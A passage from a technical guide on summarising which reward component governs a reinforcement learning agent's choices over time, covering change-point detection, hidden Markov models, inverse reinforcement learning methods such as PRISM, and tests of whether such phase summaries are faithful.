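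A phase can mix objectives because its border is in the wrong place. Suppose every episode switches from safety to progress at step 60, but the engineer starts the second phase at step 50. That phase contains 10 steps with a progress score of 0.1 and 40 with a score of 0.9, so its mean is 0.74 and its standard deviation is 0.32. Moving the border to step 60 raises the mean to 0.9 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.

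Gkolemis and colleagues prove a theorem about this for RHALE, which divides the range of an input into bins and calculates an average effect for each. Applied to phases, it reads:

variance within the phase = average of V_t + average of (μ_t − μ)²

Here V_t is the variance between episodes at step t, μ_t is the mean score at that step, and μ is the mean for the whole phase. The first term measures how much scores differ between episodes at the same step, and the second measures how much the mean score changes during the phase.

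In the example with the misplaced border, all episodes agree at every step, so all the variance comes from the second term and a better border removes it. In the ramp from the first example, the variance is 0.16 if the engineer treats steps 30 to 70 as one phase. About 0.107 of that comes from episodes that disagree at the same step, and only 0.053 from the rise in the mean. Cutting the ramp into shorter phases can therefore remove at most a third of the variance. Removing the rest requires setting the border separately for each episode, at the step where that episode switches.

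Another drawback of very short phases is that they contain few decisions. With 100 samples in 20 equal bins, or about five per bin, the estimates for x₂ were far from the true mean of 0 and standard deviation of 5. RHALE, which chooses variable bin widths automatically, used a single wide bin here and estimated both well, because x₂'s effects have the same distribution everywhere in its range. An agent's scores often change during a task, so wide phases are riskier for agents.

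### Mixtures of episodes

Some mixtures contain no switches. If progress governs 70% of episodes from start to finish and safety governs the other 30%, the mean progress score is 0.66, although no episode ever scores near 0.66.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, show that a model's predictions of bike rentals over the day follow one pattern on working days and another on days off, and that the average curve hides the difference. They attribute such aggregation bias mainly to interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Their method repeatedly splits the data into regions, choosing splits that make the individual effects within each region more alike.

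Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) quantify the same case in *Effector*. Their neural network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days. The average effect of the hour moves the prediction by about 122 rentals, and individual effects typically differ from that average by 96. Splitting first by working day, and then by temperature or year, reduces this difference to 55. One average curve per input accounts for 70.3% of the variance in the model's predictions, and using separate curves for each region raises this to 90.2%.

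A split that makes a group more uniform can still be redundant. Separate curves for the effect of the year would, on their own, have added 2.6 percentage points of explained variance, but the software left them out because the split for the hour had already captured the same interaction. A phase summary could use a similar rule. If the flights that start on the left are mostly the same ones that start with a hard push, splitting by both makes the summary longer without explaining much more.

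Splitting the data also leaves some variation within each subgroup. In an example from *fmeffects* (2023), the effect of a 5-degree rise in temperature has a standard deviation of 611 over all the data, and 437 and 355 in the two subgroups found by a decision tree. The subgroup averages describe their members better than the overall average does, but many members still differ widely from them.

Averaging over a mixture of episodes can even produce a false trend when the episodes differ in length. Suppose progress governs 50 episodes, which end at evenly spread steps from 100 to 200, and safety governs another 50, which all last 300 steps. If the progress score is always 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, its mean is 0.5 up to step 100, 0.37 at step 150 and 0.1 from step 200. The agent appears to shift gradually from progress to safety, but its priority never changes within an episode.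 The mean falls because the progress episodes end sooner, so a plot of averages over time should also show how many episodes remain at each step.

### The case for averaging

Single scores are often too noisy to interpret. Suppose safety favours the chosen action by 1 point at every decision, but each estimate of this difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The estimate has the wrong sign in 42% of decisions. The mean of 400 independent estimates has a standard error of only 0.25, so its sign is almost certainly right.

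A neural network's errors are rarely independent, because similar states produce similar errors. If 400 decisions give no more information than 16 independent ones would, the standard error is 1.25 and the mean still has the wrong sign 21% of the time. Averaging also cannot remove an error that is the same in every state.

Near-ties are another good reason to average. Suppose progress has a true advantage only 0.1 points larger than safety's, and the estimated gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The component with the larger estimated advantage then changes on about half of all steps, so a 100-step phase would contain about 49 switches caused only by estimation error. The air-combat researchers averaged over regions because of jumps between neighbouring states, and some of those jumps may have been errors of this kind.

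Even with perfect estimates, a switch of the governing component can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose safety's advantage falls steadily from 10 points to 0 over 100 steps, while progress's advantage rises from 0 to 10. The governing component switches from safety to progress halfway through, but the advantages barely change, from 5.1 and 4.9 at step 49 to 4.9 and 5.1 at step 51. A smooth curve therefore describes this agent better than a sharp border does.

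A smooth average is accurate when individual episodes also change smoothly. The psychologist Harris fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats and found that responding often began late but then increased fairly gradually. The gradual rise was therefore not a product of averaging, although averaging would still have blurred the rats' different starting times.

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about brain cells whose average activity ramps up before a decision. The ramp could come from single steps in activity that happen at different times, or from activity that builds up with random fluctuations (drift-diffusion). Talluri and Nienborg (2024) explain in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* that averages could not settle the dispute, because several mechanisms produce similar averages.

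For *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 cells at once while two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Combining many cells made the signal clear enough to follow on a single trial, where it wandered up and down. Across six moments in 5,927 trials with weak or no net motion, the variance between trials grew over time, and the correlations between moments closely followed those expected from drift-diffusion. The ramp seen in the average across trials therefore reflected a real upward trend, but averaging hid the random part of the signal, which helps explain why choices and reaction times vary.

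The growth in variance alone would not have been enough. In the ramp example, the standard deviation between episodes also grows, from 0 at step 30 to 0.4 at step 50, then falls back to 0 at step 70. The shape of the distribution is more informative. Halfway up the ramp, half of the episodes score 0.1 and half score 0.9, whereas gradual change would produce many scores in between.

Single traces do not always settle the question either. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports that a statistical model classified about half of the trials as ramps and half as steps. The paper favours ramps because of other evidence. An engineer may likewise have to leave some changes of objective unclassified.

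### Figures to report with the mean

Five agents can have the same mean progress score of 0.66 over a 100-step phase and still behave very differently:

| Agent | Standard deviation | 10th to 90th percentile | Decisions progress wins | Range across episodes | Changes of governing component per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score of 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 to 0.66 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Steady rise from 0.42 to 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.47 to 0.85 | 83% | 83% | 1 |
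| Safety for 30 steps, then progress for 70 | 0.37 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Safety for 3 steps, then progress for 7, repeated | 0.37 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 70% | 70% | 19 |
| Progress throughout 70% of episodes, safety throughout the rest | 0.37 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 70% | 0% or 100% | 0 |

The standard deviation separates the constant mixture and the gradual change from the other three agents, and the percentiles show roughly how far apart the scores are. Neither separates a single switch from repeated switching or from a mixture of episodes, because those three agents have the same collection of scores. The engineer can identify the mixture of episodes by calculating the share of decisions won in each episode, but can identify repeated switching only by keeping the decisions in order.

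The share of decisions won does not reflect how large each win is, so progress gets 100% for the first agent even though safety makes up about a third of the total score in each decision.

With real data, estimation errors also increase the standard deviation. If the measured action differences have a standard deviation of 5, and their errors have a standard deviation of 4 and are independent of the true differences, the variances add. The true differences then have a variance of about 25 − 16 = 9 and a standard deviation of about 3. Errors also inflate the number of changes in the last column, and an agent with a near-tie can show more changes than the agent that really does alternate. The count therefore means little until the engineer decides how large a change must be, and how long it must last, to qualify as a switch.

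## Finding the switches before averaging

An engineer can average out the noise without blurring the switches by finding the switches within each episode, lining the episodes up on them, and averaging the scores within each segment. The engineer then reports how the switch times vary.

In the earlier example, the progress score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between steps 30 and 70. The summary now shows a mean score of 0.1 before the switch and 0.9 after it, instead of a ramp. It also gives the median switch step, 50, and the range that contains 80% of switches, steps 34 to 66.

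### Change-point detection

A change point is a time at which a series abruptly changes its statistical properties, such as its mean. A common way to find change points is to divide the series into segments, measure how badly a constant fits each one, and charge a penalty for every break. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, write the total to minimise as

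Σ_i C(segment i) + βm

C measures how poorly a segment fits, for example by its squared error around its own mean, m is the number of breaks, and β is the penalty for each break. Without a penalty, a break after every step would fit best.

Suppose an episode has the progress scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, so each score is off by 0.4 or 0.3, and the squared errors add up to 1.00. A break after the fourth score creates segments with means of 0.15 and 0.85. Each score is then off by 0.05, and the squared errors add up to 0.02. The break reduces the total by 0.98, so it is kept if the penalty for adding it is below 0.98.

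| Breaks | Squared error | Total with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After step 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| After step 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| After step 5 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| After steps 1 and 4 | 0.017 | 0.217 |
| After every step | 0 | 0.70 |

Each further break improves the fit by at most about 0.0033, so any penalty between 0.0033 and 0.98 gives the same single switch. With real scores, the range of penalties that give the same result is rarely this wide.

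The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for balancing fit against complexity, sets the penalty at p log n when misfit is measured as twice the negative log-likelihood, where n is the number of steps and p is the number of parameters each break adds. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², this corresponds to a penalty of σ²p log n on the squared error. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and two parameters per break (its position and the new mean), the penalty for the eight scores is about 0.01, which gives one switch.

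*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes β as a smoothing parameter, and changing it can change the result. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives a fast way to find the best segmentation for each penalty in a range. An engineer can then see which switches persist across the range and which depend on one setting.

Trying every possible set of breaks would take far too long, but the best solution for a long series contains the best solutions for shorter ones. If F(s) is the lowest total for the first s steps, then

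F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(steps t+1 to s) + β]

where t is the last break before s. Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT, speeds this up by discarding values of t that can never again be the best last break. For a 300-step flight, even the slower version needs only about 45,000 segment costs.

An exact search like this is especially useful for short switches. Binary segmentation, an older and faster method, adds one break at a time and stops when no single break saves more than the penalty. In the earlier 400-step episode, safety scores 0.95 for five steps and 0.05 for the rest. If those five steps fall in the middle, isolating them takes two breaks, which together save 4.0, but the best single break saves only 0.05. With a penalty of 1, binary segmentation misses the switch, while an exact search finds it. Killick and colleagues also found PELT substantially more accurate than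 binary segmentation in simulations.

### When a constant is the wrong description

Neighbouring states tend to have similar estimation errors, so scores can drift away from their mean and back even when the agent's priorities stay the same. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, describe the same problem in the global temperature record. Some analyses find a surge in warming after 1974, but it is no longer statistically significant once the model allows each year's error to depend on the previous year's, with a correlation of about 0.53. The surge would have to be at least 55% larger for the analysis to detect it.

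An engineer can estimate this correlation from stretches without an obvious switch and raise the penalty accordingly. For errors of this kind, a correlation of φ multiplies the variance of a long average by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is about 3.3 when φ is 0.53.

An agent that starts to alternate between two components every few steps may keep the same mean score. In a medical example from Grantham and colleagues, the surface temperature of a pig's liver outside the body fluctuated strongly for about ten hours, then became much steadier as the organ stopped being usable for a transplant. To find this kind of change in variability, the cost function has to account for each segment's variance.

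Gradual changes cause false switches. If a score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, a penalty of 1 produces two breaks, because three flat segments give the lowest penalised error. An engineer should therefore also fit sloped segments and use BIC to choose between the flat and sloped fits.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object to discrete segments more generally, arguing that they impose artificial boundaries on behaviour that changes smoothly and that several tendencies can be active at once. A mouse grooming its side, for example, may combine a grooming pattern with a turning pattern. The objection partly applies to an agent trained on a fixed sum of rewards, since every component is in the sum at every step. A switch means that a different component now decides the agent's choice, not that the others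 have stopped contributing.

The search can use several components at once by adding up their squared errors. *X-BCD* (2026) does this with many measurements from smart-home sensors to look for changes in people's behaviour. Squaring makes one large change count for more than small fluctuations in all the other measurements.

*Pi-Change* (2026) lowers the penalty for a break at times when other information gives reason to expect a change. For the lander, the engineer could lower the penalty around the first leg contact. If so, the summary should not present a match between the switch and the contact as a discovery, because the lower penalty made that match more likely.

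### Flicker and short switches

Estimation errors can make the governing component appear to change rapidly. A common way to remove this flicker is to set a minimum duration for each segment. According to *X-BCD*, noise creates extra segments if the minimum is too short, and the method misses meaningful changes if it is too long.

When flicker lasts as long as a real switch, no minimum duration can remove the flicker and keep the switch. In a 100-step near-tie like the earlier one, about three runs of five or more steps with the same leader will occur by chance. A ten-step minimum removes almost all of them, but it also removes a real five-step correction of a dangerous tilt.

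The size of the lead is a better way to tell a near-tie from a brief but important switch. In a near-tie, one component leads another by about as much as the estimation error, whereas during a dangerous tilt the lead may be many times larger. The engineer can therefore set a minimum duration for the main segments and separately list every run, however short, in which another component's advantage exceeds that of the segment's governing component by, say, three times the typical error.

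Each entry should give the episode, the starting step, the duration, the state, the size of the lead and what happened next. A reader could then distinguish the moment when the walking robot steadied itself at the pit from the moment after which it stood still.

A long list of decisions will contain some false alarms. If two components were exactly tied throughout 200 flights of 300 steps, normally distributed errors would push each of them past the threshold about 80 times. Requiring two such decisions in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms if the errors were independent. But similar states share errors, so it is safer to train a second set of component values and keep only the exceptions that appear in both.

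### Hidden Markov models

Change-point detection treats every segment as new, so if an agent goes from progress to safety and back to progress, the method estimates three separate means. A hidden Markov model instead assumes a small number of recurring modes, such as "progress governs" and "safety governs". Each mode has its own distribution of scores and its own probabilities of continuing or switching to another mode at the next step. The engineer can't observe the modes directly and infers them from the scores.

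For the eight scores, suppose the modes have means of 0.15 and 0.85, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a 90% chance of continuing at each step. Continuing is then nine times as likely as switching. In finding the most probable sequence of modes, this has the same effect as adding a penalty of 2σ² ln 9, or about 0.18, to the squared error for each switch. The most probable sequence therefore also switches after the fourth step.

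The penalty now corresponds to an expected duration. If a mode has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, it lasts ten steps on average. With a 99% chance, it lasts 100 steps on average and the penalty rises to 0.37. However, a constant chance of switching makes one step the most likely duration, which poorly describes an agent that always spends at least 50 steps descending.

The Baum-Welch algorithm estimates all these quantities from many episodes together and gives the probability of each mode at each step, so the summary can mark uncertain steps. The engineer still has to choose the number of modes. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) note that some models without a preset number of modes create redundant ones and switch rapidly between them. A later version reduced the problem by favouring longer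 stays in each mode.

### Lining the episodes up

Episodes may differ in how many switches they contain, so the engineer should group them by the order of their governing components before aligning them. For example, 150 flights might go from position to velocity, 38 might go from position to tilt, back to position, and then to velocity, and 12 might never switch. Aligning all 200 on a single switch would mix different kinds of behaviour. Within each group, the engineer averages over each segment of each flight, then averages the results for each segment across flights.

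Zhu and colleagues' work with mice shows the effect of alignment. In one task, a mouse chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once at least 20 trials had passed and the mouse had chosen correctly in 75% of the last 15. The researchers averaged the results by trial position within the blocks between these moves. The average shows the mice switching from their reliable strategy to exploration after each move, then returning to it. In a maze task, by contrast, they averaged 200 trajectories without aligning them on the switches. In that average, the probability that the mice were looking for water appears to decline gradually, even though the model switches between separate goals.

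Lining episodes up at their switches can exaggerate the jump there, as it can with learning curves. One remedy is to train two sets of component values from different random starting points, find the switches with one set, and average the scores from the other. This helps only to the extent that the two sets make different errors.

It helps to report switch times relative to events and physical conditions as well as in steps. For example, a switch from position to velocity might vary by 60 steps between flights but always occur at about the same height, which would make height a better phase border than step count.

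### When the reward components are hidden

The methods so far require component values. These are unavailable if the engineer has only recordings of an agent, or if the agent is an animal or a person operating a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. It usually assumes that better actions are more likely:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

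Under this rule, an action whose Q-value is 1 point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm looks for a reward that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes one reward for the whole recording. Michini and How's 2012 method instead explains each decision by a subgoal, typically a single rewarded location. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) point out that this method ignores the order of decisions when assigning them to subgoals, so it has difficulty telling a mistake from a real change of intention. They developed a version that takes timing into account.

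*SWIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) divides robot tasks at transitions that occur consistently across demonstrations, then learns a reward for each part. Requiring consistency guards against noise but may exclude rare, short switches.

Zhu and colleagues combine a hidden Markov model with inverse reinforcement learning. Each mode has its own reward, and the algorithm estimates the rewards and the switches together. They tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that heads for a goal on a 5 × 5 grid but has a 30% chance of changing its intention each time it hits a barrier. The inferred probability that the agent had given up matched the true probability over time. A method that assumes smoothly changing rewards overestimated this probability at first and underestimated it after step 8.

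Their model also predicted the mice's movements better than the smooth method did, and they conclude that a step function probably describes changes of intention better. But their model had already predicted the simulated agent better with only one reward, probably because it calculates rewards more accurately. The gap between the methods therefore doesn't measure only the benefit of modelling sudden switches.

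A model can also switch too often because it lacks memory. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of a switch depend on the current location, and the reward depend on the previous location as well as the current one. It uses recordings of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations, where a mouse could get water at most once every 90 seconds. Simpler models switched rapidly between goals. With both dependencies, the segments were longer, and visits to the water port consistently came near the end of water-seeking segments.

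Rapid switching can therefore mean that the state description is missing relevant information. Adding memory of earlier states does not always help, though. For mice in an empty arena, letting the reward depend on the previous state made predictions worse, possibly because the researchers had merged repeated behaviours into single steps.

### PRISM

Some switches depend on an agent's whole experience up to that point. Remembering a fixed number of past locations quickly becomes impractical, since two locations in the 127-location maze already give 16,129 combinations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) proposes PRISM, which uses a small recurrent neural network to update an internal summary of the episode at every step. From this summary, PRISM calculates a probability f_k for each of K intentions, each with its own reward.

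PRISM then combines these probabilities with how well each reward explains the recorded action:

P(intention k at step i) = f_k π_k(a_i|s_i) / Σ_j f_j π_j(a_i|s_i)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to the mouse seeking water and 0.3 to it going home, and the mouse then turns towards home. If this turn has a probability of 0.1 under the water reward and 0.8 under the home reward, the probability that the mouse is going home rises to (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.77.

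Fitting the model alternates between calculating these probabilities and improving the network and rewards. Sheng and colleagues prove that each improvement splits exactly into separate problems. The formula multiplies the network's probability by the action's probability, so its logarithm is a sum in which one term depends only on the network and each of the others depends on a single reward. The algorithm can therefore train the network separately and calculate each reward directly with least squares, giving more weight to steps that probably belong to that reward's intention.

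The first test of PRISM used a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. Each barrier raises a hidden counter c, and the agent's chance of giving up is 0.15c, capped at 90%, so it has a 33% chance of still pursuing its goal after three barriers. PRISM predicted held-out actions best, and its intention probabilities followed the counter in an example episode.

It recovered the rewards only slightly better than Zhu and colleagues' model. The error in the value of the recovered behaviour was 2.40 for the goal intention and 5.60 for giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for their model. An ordinary model with one reward had a lower error for the goal (2.06) but a higher one for giving up (6.74).

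For the maze, Sheng and colleagues used 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. With three intentions, PRISM scored −0.65 on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues (values closer to zero are better). If these scores are averages per action, which seems likely from their size, the models gave the mice's actual moves typical probabilities of 52% and 48%. The three rewards corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring. Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer gave −0.87, no better than a single reward, so the result depends on the type of network.

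They also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 clusters and the movements into 32. With four intentions, PRISM separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. Nobody had labelled these phases in advance, and the boundaries were sharp and consistent across objects and settings.

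The scores do not settle how many intentions there are:

| Intentions | Held-out score, maze | Held-out score, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues stopped at four intentions for the robot because adding more produced very brief segments, such as small adjustments of the gripper. Leaving these segments out makes the summary easier to read, but some of them could belong on a list of exceptions.

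The scores may also be inflated because, in the grid and the maze, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the held-out score uses the resulting intention probabilities, the network receives the action the model is supposed to predict. It could then give more weight to whichever reward fits that action, and more rewards would mean more options. A stricter test would give the network only earlier actions.

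For the maze, Sheng and colleagues also penalised changes in the intention probabilities between neighbouring steps. Segment length therefore depends partly on the chosen penalty, as in change-point detection.

### Looking for the fewest switches

Another approach is to look for the smallest number of reward changes that can explain the behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result about which rewards fit a given policy:

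r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here ν is any function of time and state that is zero at the end of the episode. There are infinitely many choices of ν, and each gives a different reward that fits the same policy perfectly. The extra terms are potential-based shaping, with −ν as the potential.

The algorithm starts at the end of the episode and works backwards. It extends a segment for as long as one constant reward can explain all the behaviour within it, then starts a new segment. Every segment reaches as far back as possible, so no other solution has fewer switches.

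They tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with five reward changes at random times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, it found all five. Given only recorded trajectories, it needed a great many of them:

| Trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The algorithm never found more switches than there were, so with limited data the number it finds is best read as a minimum. It needs a lot of data because it estimates separate action probabilities for every state at every time step.

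It also assumes that the reward changes at the same time step in every episode. If some landers switch at step 100 and others at step 150, pooling them produces a policy that mixes the two priorities between those steps, so the averaging problem arises before the search for switches begins.

### One fixed reward or several

In Shehab and colleagues' formula, if ν is zero everywhere, the reward is log π_t(a|s). An agent's policy usually stays fixed after training, so this reward does too. As long as every action has some chance of occurring, this one reward can explain the behaviour perfectly, so the smallest possible number of reward changes is zero.

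This is compatible with a phase summary, because the governing component can switch while the reward function stays the same. But if a method such as PRISM divides a lander's flight into three intentions, the intentions are convenient descriptions of parts of one policy and aren't evidence that the agent's goals changed.

According to Šošić and colleagues, if an agent returns to the same state and acts differently, either its goals have changed or one of the actions was a mistake. With fixed goals, it would have no reason to choose differently the second time.

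This reasoning works only if the state includes everything the agent responds to. A taxi might pass the same corner twice, first on its way to the passenger and then on its way to the destination. If the state records only the taxi's position, the taxi seems to have changed goals. One fixed reward explains both trips once the state also records whether the passenger is on board.

The original maze study, *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, found that a mouse's earlier moves partly constrained its choices at junctions. An engineer whose model leaves out those moves could mistake a search habit for a new goal. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, offer an alternative method, which infers one fixed reward that depends on past events. An engineer should try such a model, or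 add the missing information to the state, before concluding that an agent's goals have changed.

### When the two routes agree

An engineer who has the component values can also look for switches using only the agent's behaviour, then compare them with the switches found from the scores. The comparison is informative only if the behaviour-based method receives no component scores, rewards or phase borders. The engineer should also fix the number of intentions and the penalties before seeing the switches found from the scores.

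Even then, the two methods may agree on a switch at the first leg contact simply because every action has different effects once the craft touches the ground. Agreement on how the timing varies between flights is better evidence. If the component scores switch 20 steps before contact in some flights and 60 in others, and the behaviour-based method finds the same differences, leg contact cannot explain the match.

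The two methods should also identify the same change. The engineer can check this by testing whether the intention and the governing component favour the same actions in the same states. Comparing the inferred reward directly with the component is unreliable, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

A mismatch can occur even when both methods are correct. If slowing down serves both position and velocity, the governing component can switch without visibly changing behaviour, so no method based on behaviour alone could detect the switch. If behaviour changes but the scores do not, the engineer should check for inaccurate component values or a missing component, such as SAC's entropy bonus.

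## Testing whether the summary is true

Even when component scores and behaviour indicate the same switches, a summary may be wrong, because both depend on the engineer's choice of measures, borders and penalties. Predicting the agent's choices in new episodes is the weakest test of a summary, removing the component it names is a stronger one, and recovering switches that the engineer planted is the strongest. Repeating the analysis across training runs then shows how widely the result holds.

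Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that summaries built by clustering typically have no formal check on how closely they reflect the agent's decisions or how well they apply to new situations.

### Predicting unseen choices

The engineer sets some episodes aside before choosing any borders or thresholds, then uses the finished summary to predict the agent's actions in those episodes. For each step of a phase that the summary lists as governed by progress, the engineer predicts the action with the highest progress value.

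Many decisions cannot be used to test the summary because the reward components favour the same action. Suppose a delivery vehicle makes 1,000 choices between two actions, and its progress and safety components agree on 800 of them. Any summary predicts those 800 correctly. A summary that also gets 150 of the other 200 right has an accuracy of 95%, but one that named the wrong component in every phase would still reach 85%. On the 200 choices where the components disagree, the two summaries score 75% and 25%, so accuracy on those choices is the figure to report.

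In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations by using them to predict what an agent would do. They trained three agents in Crafter, an open-world game: one with extra rewards for diamond-related achievements, one with extra rewards for holding many items, and one with penalties for attacking monsters. A language model read each explanation and derived five predictions, each giving a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take. The researchers made each change and ran the agent to see whether it took the predicted action.

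Across 41 scenarios, five ways of producing explanations had prediction scores between 14% and 20%. A sixth method, which tested doubtful claims on the agent before writing the final text, scored 46%. Having the language model reflect on its draft without testing anything scored 18%. The explanations with the lowest prediction score were rated 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, so a readable explanation can be a poor guide to the agent.

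The 46% should be read with caution because the researchers tested each explanation on predictions derived from its own claims, so simple claims could lead to easier tests. The winning method also checked its claims by editing states, the same method the researchers used to score them. An engineer comparing several phase summaries should test them all on the same decisions.

A prediction test is harder to pass by copying old behaviour if the task changes. Shehab and colleagues recovered rewards from behaviour in one grid, then calculated the best policy for those rewards in a grid with added barriers. They scored each policy by how probable it made the best behaviour under the true rewards in the new grid. Scores closer to zero are better. The policy from the recovered rewards scored −1.252, almost the same as the policy from the true rewards (−1.250), while the old policy, unchanged, scored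 −1.285. Rewards recovered by an earlier method led to a score of −1.355, worse than the old policy. For the lander, the engineer could add wind and check whether the summary still predicts the agent's choices better than a list of its usual actions does.

Readers may predict the agent's behaviour accurately from a summary that names the wrong governing component. For example, if the position and velocity rewards favour the same action throughout the descent, readers could predict the flight equally well from a summary naming either one.

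### Removing the named component

To test the claim that position governs the descent, the engineer recalculates the best action at every recorded step without the position component, and counts how often it changes. These figures are invented:

| Component removed | Actions changed in descent | In approach | In touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 61% | 9% | 4% |
| Velocity | 14% | 58% | 11% |
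| Tilt | 12% | 10% | 13% |

The low figures matter as much as the high ones. If removing position also changed 55% of actions during the approach, position would be important in both phases, and there would be little reason to separate them.

Researchers commonly test an explanation of an agent by removing the features or states it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They may also remove the parts marked as unimportant, which should make little difference. For a phase summary, though, performance alone is too coarse a measure. A lander without its position reward might come down gently beside the pad and still collect the landing bonus, so the engineer should also count changed actions.

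The test is circular if the engineer chose the governing component by influence and then repeats the calculation with the same component values. Using a separately trained set of values makes the test more independent. The engineer can also run the agent in the simulator without the component for one phase and restore it when the phase ends. This shows the consequences of removing the component, but after several changed actions the craft may be in states the original agent never visited, where its values are unreliable, so the first few changes are the most informative.

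In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions without using the critic, so removing a component from the critic's sum does not change the agent's behaviour. The engineer can measure only how the critic would change the actor in further training, which the gradient version of influence approximates.

### Why retraining gives a different answer

When the engineer removes a component from a fixed agent, the remaining component values still assume that the agent will follow its old policy afterwards. A retrained agent can change its later actions too. For component c, the two tests compare the original action with

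fixed agent: argmax_a Σ_{k≠c} Q_k^π(s,a)

retrained agent: argmax_a Σ_{k≠c} Q_k^{π′}(s,a)

where π is the original policy and π′ is the best policy for the reward without c.

Suppose the delivery vehicle can take route A or route B. Route B leads to an icy bridge, which the vehicle can cross or avoid by a detour.

| Plan | Progress | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Route B with the detour | 40 | 0 | 40 |
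| Route B across the bridge | 60 | −30 | 30 |

The vehicle's policy is to take the detour at the bridge, so route B is worth 40 and the vehicle chooses route A. Removing safety from the first choice leaves progress values of 45 for route A and 40 for route B, and the vehicle still chooses route A. A vehicle retrained without safety would cross the bridge, so it would value route B at 60 and choose it. Safety is the reason the original vehicle avoids route B, yet the fixed-agent test shows no influence from safety. The vehicle never reaches the bridge, so safety might not appear in the phase summary.

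A lander retrained without its shaping rewards may never learn to fly, and its actions would then differ throughout the task because it is incompetent. Two agents trained on identical rewards also differ by chance. The engineer therefore needs to train several agents with the component being tested and several without it, and check that both groups can do the task.

### The failure-weight experiment

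MacGlashan and colleagues retrained agents after seeing a possible problem in the influence scores. Early in their walking robot's training, the falling penalty had more influence than the forward reward. When they raised the penalty's weight gradually from 0.01 to 1 instead of keeping it at 1, early forward progress improved. They had suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, because a robot that moves at random on the obstacle course is far more likely to fall than to walk.

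This is good evidence that the full penalty slowed early progress. The weight ended at 1, so the benefit did not require a permanently milder penalty. The result is weaker evidence for the influence score, because reducing the penalty for falls encourages a robot to walk whether or not that penalty governs its choices. Lowering the weight of a component with little influence, such as the penalty for head movement, would be a useful comparison. If that helped just as much, the score would not have identified the cause.

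The benefit was also in early learning. MacGlashan and colleagues say that their method eventually produced good policies on this course without extra tuning. The experiment compares stages of training, so it does not test their account of a single run, in which the penalty took over when the trained robot reached a pit.

### Planting switches

An engineer can know the right answer by building an agent that switches at a known time. One way is to train one agent for progress alone and another for safety alone, freeze both, and use a timer to switch control from one to the other at a random step. The network that learns the component values needs an input showing which policy is in control, because the values must describe the combined agent. The search for switches must not receive this input.

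The test set should include permanent switches, short switches of perhaps 3, 5 and 10 steps, gradual changes, and episodes with no switch. If a permanent switch happens at step T and the method places it at step T̂, the error is T̂ − T. The median absolute error measures how precise the method is, and the median signed error shows whether it tends to place switches early or late. For example, heavy smoothing might make the method place every switch eight steps late.

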